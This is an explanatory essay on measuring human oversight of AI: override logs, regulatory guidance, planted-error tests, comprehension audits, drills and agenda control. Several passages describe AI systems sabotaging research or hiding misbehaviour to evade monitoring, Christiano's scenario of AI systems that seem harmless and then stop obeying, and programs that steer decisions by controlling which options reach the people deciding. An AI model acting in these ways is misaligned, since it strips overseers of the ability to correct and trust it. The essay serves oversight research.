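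The published figures for cord pulls count requests for help, not vetoes. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that a pull lights a lamp and a supervisor hurries over while the line keeps moving to a fixed position. The line stops there only if the worker and supervisor have not solved the problem. According to Gemba Academy, workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts or need help. The figures don't include the number of actual stops, which would be the veto count.

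The design is still a good model for how quickly a refusal should take effect. The line stops unless someone resolves the problem, so a worker doesn't need to persuade a manager first. With a vehicle leaving each station about every 55 seconds, the stop comes within roughly a minute. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, reportedly said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Every count of vetoes has the same ambiguity, because a low count can mean either that there are few problems or that people aren't refusing when they should.

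### Where regulators already expect such evidence

US bank regulators asked for override records long before current AI systems existed. The OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, issued guidance with the Federal Reserve on managing the risks of statistical models. The regulators asked banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed revision. The guidance did not include a similar warning about a low override rate.

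The main worry was that staff would interfere too much. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score, although a temporary rise is acceptable while staff learn to trust a new system. Examiners were to review the number and types of overrides and their effect on the quality of the bank's loans. The FDIC did see a danger in too few exceptions to lending policy, a related subject, because a complete lack of them may mean that the policy is too general to limit risk. A bank that kept these records to look for a rise in overrides could also use them to look for a fall.

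The 2011 guidance also came close to a test of effective authority for the staff who check a bank's models. It suggested that their influence might show in "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank had changed a model, or its use, because of their work. A bank could meet that standard only with a record of successful objections. The OCC also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, which is another reason to count overrides in each direction separately.

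On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which does not mention overrides. It still calls for experts with enough standing to get a model changed, but it drops the suggestion about actual instances. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still apply their own risk controls to them. The guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

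European law is stricter about the ability to intervene but vaguer about proof. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a working way to stop a high-risk system, but sets no minimum override rate that would flag a stop button nobody has ever pressed. It also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the article does not specify well how much they must understand.

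According to the European Parliament, the article does not apply to the Annex III uses, such as hiring, until December 2027, or to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover until August 2, 2028. The delay is partly because Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies are meant to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

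An organization preparing for Article 14 could start with the indicators above, but it should log more than corrections. For Gaube and colleagues, intervening also includes halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision to someone more senior, and retraining or redesigning the system. An examiner who keeps reporting a fault until the developers fix it has exercised control, but an override log might not record those reports.

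Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that puts a person in the process escapes this rule only if that person's involvement is meaningful. Logs can help regulators judge whether it is, including the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies similar rules. If an employer's records show 10,000 rejections at a median of three seconds each, and no manager ever accepted an applicant whom the tool had marked down, the employer will struggle to argue that its managers were making the decisions. The ICO also requires the people involved to be competent, which is harder to judge from a log.

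### Records for companies that automate AI research

Companies that develop AI now use it for much of their research, and a lapse in oversight of that research could affect every later system. Five of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for these companies directly concern oversight. The ratings below are theirs, and sensitivity means how much disclosing the figures might harm a company.

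| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and what oversight people exercised | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. Researchers' time | The share of time that goes to each activity, including review of AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, the review it received, and when each defect came to light | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
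| 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and the human approval that each action needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Metric 7 is a survey that a company could build into its sign-off process. Researchers would report whether AI produced the options they chose from, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made recommendations that people adopted without significant change, or raised a concern that changed the decision. The question about options is especially useful because an override log starts only after a recommendation appears, so it can't show whether AI controlled the agenda. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

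For metric 8, software would classify what is on each researcher's screen. If AI output doubles while review hours stay the same, people are spending half as long on each item. The software cannot measure mental effort or thinking done away from the desk, and employees may object to the surveillance.

Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the oversight gap directly. The company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs of how someone monitored a training run, then compare the defects in work that received careful review, light review or none. This would reveal errors that reviewers had approved, which an override log leaves out. It also takes the most work of the five metrics. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, some defects surface only years later, and a company's tests may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

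Metric 10 has a more awkward flaw, because an AI system trying to subvert the research may also try to avoid detection. A drop in incidents could mean that the systems are safer or that the monitoring is worse. Some apparent sabotage may also be a system misunderstanding its instructions.

Chan and colleagues recommend starting with metrics 7, 8 and 14, even though a company has to decide which decisions are high-stakes before it can use metric 7. They also want companies to read the metrics together, because more AI in high-stakes decisions may be harmless by itself but is alarming if defects are rising too. They concede that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so a company may have little time to intervene once the figures look bad. The permission list seems most likely to give early warning, though a company may grant exceptions to it freely or let its staff approve requests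 without checking them.

Bodkin and colleagues also object that the metrics come without a threshold, so a company can watch its figures worsen for a year and never reach a point where it must act. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures of this kind. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, meaning the AI completed most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. OpenAI reports how often its AI agents need human intervention on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits.

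A supporter of using records could answer that a company can set thresholds from its own history. It might investigate whenever the override rate on high-stakes work halves within a quarter or hasty approvals pass 10%, and require a senior person's signature for each new unapproved action. These rules would be arbitrary at first, and staff might learn to stay just within them, but they would require someone to examine such cases.

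The harder problem is that the log does not show investigators why staff intervened. For Bodkin and colleagues, the intervention rate comes closest, of the published figures, to measuring whether staff understand the work, but it does not separate people who understand the code from people who react only to its output. One researcher may send code back because she has found a flaw in its logic, and another because it crashed, but the log records the same entry for both.

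## The view that people must be tested to know whether they are in control

A short oral test would distinguish those two researchers. Their manager could show each of them the code and, without letting them use an AI assistant, ask why it failed and what else the same flaw might break. The researcher who had found the flaw could answer, while the one who had only seen the crash probably couldn't. People who favor testing argue that control depends on what people could do if the system went wrong. In their view, logs are not enough because they record only what people did, and a reliable system rarely gives people a chance to show that ability.

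Likewise, the claims office cannot tell from its logs whether its inattentive examiners could still catch errors if they tried. To find out, it could slip 50 wrong recommendations into the ordinary queue without warning, then give the same examiners another 50 mixed with sound files and tell them to look for mistakes. If they caught 5% without warning and 80% when told to look, they would still be able to spot errors but would have stopped routinely checking for them, and more time per file might be enough to restore the habit. If they caught few either way, the office would have to retrain them before relying on their review again.

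An organization would also have to repeat the tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need for oversight, so an examiner who passed when hired might fail three years later.

### Planted errors

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger proposes testing directly for rubber-stamping by sending overseers items that they should flag and seeing whether they do. To run this test, the claims office would need errors that nobody could dispute, such as a payout on a policy that lapsed before the accident. The errors should copy mistakes that the program has really made, in similar proportions, because examiners would do misleadingly well on glaring ones. The office would then mix the planted errors in with real files and count how many the examiners changed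 or rejected.

If they catch a share h of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

With 50 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 69% and 91%. That is precise enough to tell alert examiners from inattentive ones, who would catch two or three of the 50, but too rough to reveal a slow decline. If the catch rate fell from 80% in one round to 70% in the next, the margin on the difference would be 17 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance. With 400 planted errors in each round, that margin would be six points and chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the office might need most of a year to plant that many.

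The test is also incomplete, because an examiner who rejected every file would catch every planted error. The office therefore has to include files known to be sound, to measure the false override rate as well.

### False bombs at airports

Airports have long planted errors on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If she doesn't react in time, a message appears saying she missed one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

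Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images a screener must see before her score reflects skill more than luck. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For scores that have consequences for the individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

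The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. If the threshold is 70%, a screener who really detects 80% of threats has about one chance in twelve of falling below it on 20 images, but less than one in a hundred on 100 images. The claims office's 50 planted errors are useful for judging the office as a whole, but spread over 20 examiners they would give each only two or three, too few to judge any one examiner.

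The airport's test also became less informative with time. As the average score rose toward 90% and beyond, most screeners scored near the top, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport's stated practice required replacing only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. An office that did the same with its planted errors would need to keep some at the old difficulty for comparison, because harder errors lower the catch rate even if the examiners are just as alert.

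Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted detection of real threats by comparing them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised a screener's odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so someone who scores 90% on projections will probably miss more than a tenth of real threats. The scores are therefore better for ranking screeners and following trends than for estimating how many real threats get through. The evidence comes from a single airport.

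The difference may arise partly because some projections look fake. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. It does little harm for people to know that tests exist, as these screeners did, provided they can't tell which items are tests. A claims examiner who notices that every planted file lacks a phone number will catch them all without learning anything about claims. To check for this problem, the office could have auditors recheck a sample of ordinary files, then compare the examiners' catch rate on real errors with their rate on planted ones.

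Rarity also distorts the measurement. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, so planting errors makes them more alert, and airports use projection partly for that reason. People do catch more while the planting continues, but an office that stopped could not assume that its last measured catch rate still held. If the claims program were wrong in 0.2% of cases, 10,000 files would contain 20 real errors and 50 planted ones, so an examiner who found an error would be right to guess that it was a test. At airports, planted threats outnumber real ones by a much larger ratio. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who raises an alarm and learns that no projection was present may dangerously conclude that the bag is safe, when she now has more reason to search it.

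Finally, somebody must stop the planted items from doing harm. At an airport this is easy because the threat is only an image on the screen, which the machine removes before the screener inspects the bag again. A planted insurance claim could lead to a real payment, so the office would need a hold, hidden from the examiner, that takes effect after her decision. If staff were inattentive, about 47 of the 50 errors planted each month would reach that hold. If it failed once in a hundred times, the test would cause a bad payment about every two months. An office could accept that risk for small sums, but a hospital could not accept it for drug doses and would have to use simulated patients.

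A commenter on Krueger's post objected that such tests favor failures that are expected and easy to stage. This seriously limits their use in the claims office, because test errors copied from last year's mistakes would not include the unfamiliar ones that came with the storm. Examiners who understand why the program recommends what it does are more likely to catch those.

### Oral examinations without AI

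Planted errors suit people who make thousands of similar decisions. A research team may approve only one large piece of work in a quarter, so questioning the team about that work makes more sense. Bodkin and colleagues propose such questioning at AI companies, in the form of comprehension audits, partly because they found that human reviewers on open-source AI projects now comment less per line of code.

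Each audit covers one contribution, a piece of work someone is accountable for, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. AI may have written most of it, but the people who directed the work and accepted the result must answer for all of it. The auditors are independent experts who work inside the company for months. They can choose contributions that are important or whose review looks superficial, but they should pick some at random so that the company can track trends.

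The auditors study the code, the design documents and the experimental records before they tell the team anything. The meeting then follows at short notice, so people don't have time to learn what they should have known when they approved the work. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defense. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or compose answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after the work was finished.

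They need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the reasons for their decisions, but good familiarity is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. The standard applies to the team, so one person can explain the data and another the code, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect.

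The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing smaller gaps, or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the team's whole unit loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

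Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented case. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to evaluate. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, colleagues reviewed every change, and all the automatic checks passed. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to training runs that stop early, the leader says the program excludes them. A colleague looks at the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could be promoted. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the test, although its logs would have looked excellent.

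In a second invented case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. She can describe what happened and list the likely causes, but when pressed she can't justify leaving out the first result. Her team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether they did it well. A company could therefore pass every audit and still have poor judgment, so it would also need to examine the quality of its decisions, as supporters of the results view recommend.

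### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a share q of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − q, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 25%, 17 audits give an over 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance of finding none is 0.75^17, or less than 0.01. Rarer failures require many more audits, according to Bodkin and colleagues' figures.

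| Share that would fail (q) | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. If one of 17 teams failed, the true share could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 29%. If all 17 passed, the company could be fairly confident only that the share was below about 16%. So with a budget of 17 audits a quarter, the company can detect a widespread loss of understanding but not an early one. Bodkin and colleagues rely on auditors to catch early losses by picking suspicious cases, but the formula no longer applies to cases picked this way.

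The formula also assumes that auditors never pass a team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognized only 60% of such teams, the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits would drop from 99% to 94%. The chance would drop further if failures clustered in certain groups, because ten audits of one careless group reveal little about the rest of the company.

### How much understanding is enough

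Setting a pass mark involves a judgment about how much people need to know. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding with which a person in a given role can still oversee an AI system. The person must be able to find errors in work that looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognize when a task should stop and go to someone more senior. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another, so an examiner who spots every contradiction in a file but never refers a doubtful claim upward is below the threshold.

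Lin and colleagues want organizations to test people on all three without AI help, in ways that fit the job. Software engineers might diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past incident. Doctors might review patient charts containing planted errors, or list the possible diagnoses without an AI summary. If people can't meet the standard, the organization should redesign the work, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can.

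The word "threshold" also implies that oversight often collapses at some point instead of declining steadily. Lin and colleagues argue for this but don't measure where that point is. In the claims office, the decline would be steady. When the program is wrong 10% of the time, each percentage point that examiners lose from their catch rate lets through ten more errors a month, whether they start at 80% or at 20%. A steep fall is more plausible when somebody must reconstruct a long chain of reasoning. A person who gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get the whole chain right 60% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 11%. An organization would have to test people on realistic failures to find where its own oversight would collapse.

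### Takeover drills

In a takeover drill, people do the work with the automation switched off. This test is stricter than Lin and colleagues' threshold, which doesn't require programmers to remember syntax or doctors to work without AI. Such a drill makes sense where people may have to take over at once, as pilots do when an autopilot disconnects.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* requires US airline pilots to complete certain exercises in a full flight simulator every 24 months. They fly slowly by hand, fly without a reliable airspeed reading, and recover from a stall and other dangerous positions. Captains also need a proficiency check every 12 months and either a check or an approved simulator course every six months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, a copy of the rule. Under another part of the Code, crew members who miss these deadlines automatically become unqualified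 and must retrain, so no manager has to decide whether a weak pilot may keep flying through a busy season.

A separate rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, requires pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, but it does not test how well they fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert for airlines, advises against similar quotas for flying by hand, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It recommends that airlines assess manual flying in training and encourage it on ordinary flights when conditions permit, leaving the decision to the captain.

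The claims office could hold a drill by turning off the program for an afternoon and giving examiners old claims with known answers. The drill would measure both their speed and their accuracy. If a claim takes 30 minutes without the program, 20 examiners who each work 160 hours a month can handle 6,400 claims a month. The office receives 10,000, so it would fall behind by 3,600 a month even if every decision were right. The drill should be unannounced and vary in content, because examiners who know the date and the type of claim can rehearse.

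### Cost, cramming and blame

Planted errors add little work. Fifty extra files a month, at eight minutes each, take examiners less than seven hours, plus the time needed to prepare them. Comprehension audits take far more time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, from people with rare expertise. They consider the audits well worth this effort for the leading AI companies but concede that they may be hard to extend to others. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, which removes one obstacle, although neither agreement covers tests of what staff understand.

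Staff might also cram for an audit. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder. Auditors are supposed to grade what people understood when they approved the work, but it may be difficult to distinguish that from what they learned later, especially with researchers who learn quickly. Cramming leaves somebody who understands the audited work, but it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the much larger amount of work that nobody audits.

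A more personal worry is that the organization will blame individuals for failing to understand a system that management gave them no time to study. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the team is responsible, that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review, and that a manager or executive must fix the problem. These protections would help, but they can't stop colleagues from resenting a team whose failure has delayed their release. Airports that penalize screeners for low scores offer less protection, particularly if the scores come from too few images.

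Nobody has yet tried the audits, which is the most basic objection to them. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledged this in October 2026 and proposed a trial in which two auditors grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the grading is consistent, but both auditors could still be fooled in the same way. If the trial found no gaps in the staff's understanding, either the staff understood their work or the audit failed to detect ignorance. To find out which, the company could also audit a few teams that had only a few days to study someone else's work. If those teams passed, the audit would be too easy to cram for.

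Even a sound test doesn't measure whether an institution will act when its staff find a real problem. The commenter on Krueger's post pointed out that oversight can fail even when people are able to do it, because the institution fears liability or responds slowly to a failure that its staff have correctly identified. An examiner may catch every planted error and explain every recommendation, then find that nobody will act on her warning about a real error.

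## The view that control depends on who sets the options and who can reverse course

The claims examiners could pass every one of these tests and still have little say in how the office treats its customers. Suppose the software vendor defines which losses count as storm damage, the program drafts the payment rules, and the office scrapped its old claims system two years ago. An alert examiner can correct the payout in front of her, but she can't choose a kind of payment that the program never offers. The managers can't run the office without the program, even if they come to dislike it. On the fourth view, the office therefore needs to know who decides which options people see, and whether people could still change course.

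### Systems that optimize what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a loss of control could itself produce good figures. In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can quickly score the attempts. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects institutions to get much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, while human reasoning about other goals loses influence.

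A police force, for example, can reduce complaints by doing better work or by suppressing them. Christiano expects heavy optimization to eventually favor suppression. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures, but the system would become too complex to correct without more AI, which would again pursue something measurable.

The claims office would face this problem if its vendor tuned the program to reduce complaints. If the program's letters made appeals look hopeless, complaints would fall whether or not the payouts were fair, and an examiner who checked only payouts would never discover the letters' effect. This directly challenges the results view, because the same letters would improve the office's figures and leave its customers worse off.

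Christiano doubts that everyone would agree at any one moment that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. He also describes a more sudden ending, in which some AI systems gain influence by being useful and seeming harmless, then stop cooperating once people can no longer recover from the systems' failure. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, although the leaders' formal authority has not changed.

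In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow version would last. He argued that if AI systems still followed human intentions fairly well, people would use them to build better ones and largely reverse the damage, and that if people had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost all control. Christiano accepted that the interval might be short, perhaps around a year, and said he thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe. If the interval is that short, an annual statistic might give only one reading before it was too late to act.

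### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass them on. This dependence gives people leverage even where their formal rights are weak, since workers can strike and taxpayers can resist. People lose some of this leverage if AI does the work instead. Each decision to replace people may be sensible, because the AI is cheaper or better, and an organization that refuses may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

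Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarize the argument that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences because of their own incentives. The losses can also compound. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to get those companies regulated.

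Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of national income; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision | Official statistics cover only the first |
| Culture | The share of popular content that AI systems mostly create; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are | Authorship is unclear when people edit AI drafts |
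| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes | Laws were growing more complex long before AI |

Most of these indicators are ambiguous on their own. Labor's share of income can fall because of monopolies or trade, and a country can use AI heavily in its courts while its judges and voters still make the final decisions. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that loss of control still needs a formal framework to define it, even for military systems alone, and that small losses may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

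### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer part of such a framework in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the membership of the minimal ones.

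Suppose a panel of five sets the claims office's payment rules by majority vote. Any three members who agree can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each trio. Groups of four or five can also decide, but they are not minimal. The company then gives some seats to AI systems.

| People | AI systems | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | Minimal coalitions with only AI systems |
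|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With three people on the panel, they can still overrule the AI systems, but only if all three agree. With two, they can't win any vote without support from an AI system, and the three AI systems can outvote them. The number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to four when an AI system takes the first seat, while people still hold four of the five. That is a larger drop than the next two seats cause together. The size of the minimal coalitions stays at three throughout, so it doesn't show this loss of control. It would change if the company cut the panel to three members, any two of whom could decide.

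The counts treat each member as independent, which may be wrong for AI systems. If the two AI systems on a panel with three people run the same model and always vote together, they need only one person's support to win. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the pair would win seven votes out of eight, while each person would be on the winning side in five. A company that counts coalitions should also record which of its AI systems share a model.

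Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose their say. Disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, as when the company abolishes the panel and lets the program set the rules. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, as in the table. With agenda control, an AI system shapes the options that reach the people who decide.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This describes an AI system that decides everything alone, but it also describes a five-person panel that requires unanimity, because only the whole panel can decide. The end state can therefore be judged alarming only by also using the metric for who belongs to the coalition.

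In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model would affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high, such as military uses and critical infrastructure.

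### Control over what reaches the vote

Agenda control can leave all the coalition counts unchanged. Suppose the panel is five people, so all ten minimal coalitions are human. They need a rule for roof claims, and all five would rank four possible rules in the same order, from A down to D. If a program drafts the options and presents only C and D, the panel will choose C unanimously. Any three members could have decided the vote, yet the panel has adopted its third choice. Boudreaux considers this pathway practically invisible, because people don't know about the options the AI excluded.

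A program that controls the order of proposals can influence the outcome even more. Suppose that five department heads, A to E, share a budget of $100,000 equally, and that a vendor has tuned their budgeting program to increase the vendor's fees. The program proposes one change at a time, and each head votes for any change that gives their department more money. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

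| | A | B | C | D | E | Vendor | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 37 | A, B, C |
| Second proposal | 0 | 0 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 76 | C, D, E |
| Third proposal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 96 | A, B, D |

Every proposal passes by three votes to two, and the vendor ends up with $96,000. These department heads are shortsighted, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that foresight alone doesn't protect voters in problems of this kind. An agenda setter without a vote can get her favorite outcome by adapting each proposal to the result of the last vote. The proof assumes that she knows everyone's preferences and that nobody else makes proposals. An organization can make the second assumption false by letting voters make their own proposals.

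A system can also influence a decision before anyone drafts options. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, writes that software may turn a person's need into a predicted cost and merit into a score, and so determine which futures an institution treats as realistic for that person. Ji also objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the official who uses the system and neglects whether the person affected can question the terms of the decision. If a claimant's loss fits none of the program's categories, even a careful examiner may have to choose the least inaccurate one.

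### Oversight rules that excuse a bad system

The law can make this problem worse by treating the examiner as the safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial risk-assessment tools. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide the required oversight, and that most research suggested they could not do so reliably.

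Green argues that such rules fail to help and also do harm, because a government can use the promise of human oversight to justify a system it should have rejected. If the system then makes a bad decision, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who approved it. An agency may therefore look more responsible after hiring reviewers for a faulty benefits program, even if nobody has fixed the program.

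Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm, including evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. If an algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with human oversight. An outsider could easily check whether an agency had published the evidence, but a single approval would not show whether oversight weakened later.

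Kasneci and Kasneci suggest checks that an organization could repeat. To detect what they call fictional human oversight, they would test whether reviewers have the time, evidence and protection they need to disagree, and a way to escalate a problem. The organization would also name someone responsible for the safety of the whole system, and set failure levels at which it must halt the system or go back to an earlier version. Their other indicators include two for the institution as a whole, which are how long it takes to detect and recover from a failure and what share of seriously wrong outputs it corrects before anyone acts on them. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

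### Measuring the options and the way back

To measure agenda control, an organization has to record how each decision took shape. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes how to do this for teaching software. Researchers specify one recurring decision, such as whether a student who is stuck gets a hint. They record who can choose, veto or override, which options are visible, whether the student can refuse or delay the hint, and what happens by default. A program that shows hints automatically after repeated errors gives the student less control than one that waits for a request, even if both offer the same hints.

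The claims office could similarly record who wrote each payment rule, who defined the categories, and how many rejected options the panel saw. The number of rejected options is a weak measure by itself because a program could display three options that differ by a dollar. Some AI systems also produce only one answer, so the office would have no rejected options to count.

A better check would be to ask experienced staff to draft options for 100 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the program's. Independent judges would then compare the two lists for each decision without knowing which was the program's. If the staff had thought of something clearly better in 30 cases, the program would be leaving out a better option about 30% of the time, give or take nine percentage points. The check works only if staff can still think of good options unaided, so the office should start it soon after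 adopting a program.

Measuring whether the office could reverse course requires more than a takeover drill. In the drill example, the office's 20 examiners would fall behind by 3,600 claims a month without the program, and keeping up would take about 32. If the office switched the program off and took six months to train 12 more, it would have a backlog of 21,600 claims by then. The 32 examiners could reduce that by only 240 a month, so clearing it would take seven and a half years. With 40 examiners, it would take about eight months. The office should therefore report how many trained people it would need to recover, how long recovery would take, and whether it still has usable records and software to go back to.

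Those people may also become harder to find. According to MIT's summary of an economic model, very accurate AI can weaken people's reasons to learn and so erode the shared knowledge that their learning sustains, which can lead to a tipping point. An insurer that has stopped training examiners can hire them from its competitors, but not if its competitors have stopped too. Measures of reversibility for one organization can therefore look good while the whole industry is losing the ability to recover.

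### Useful delegation or lost control

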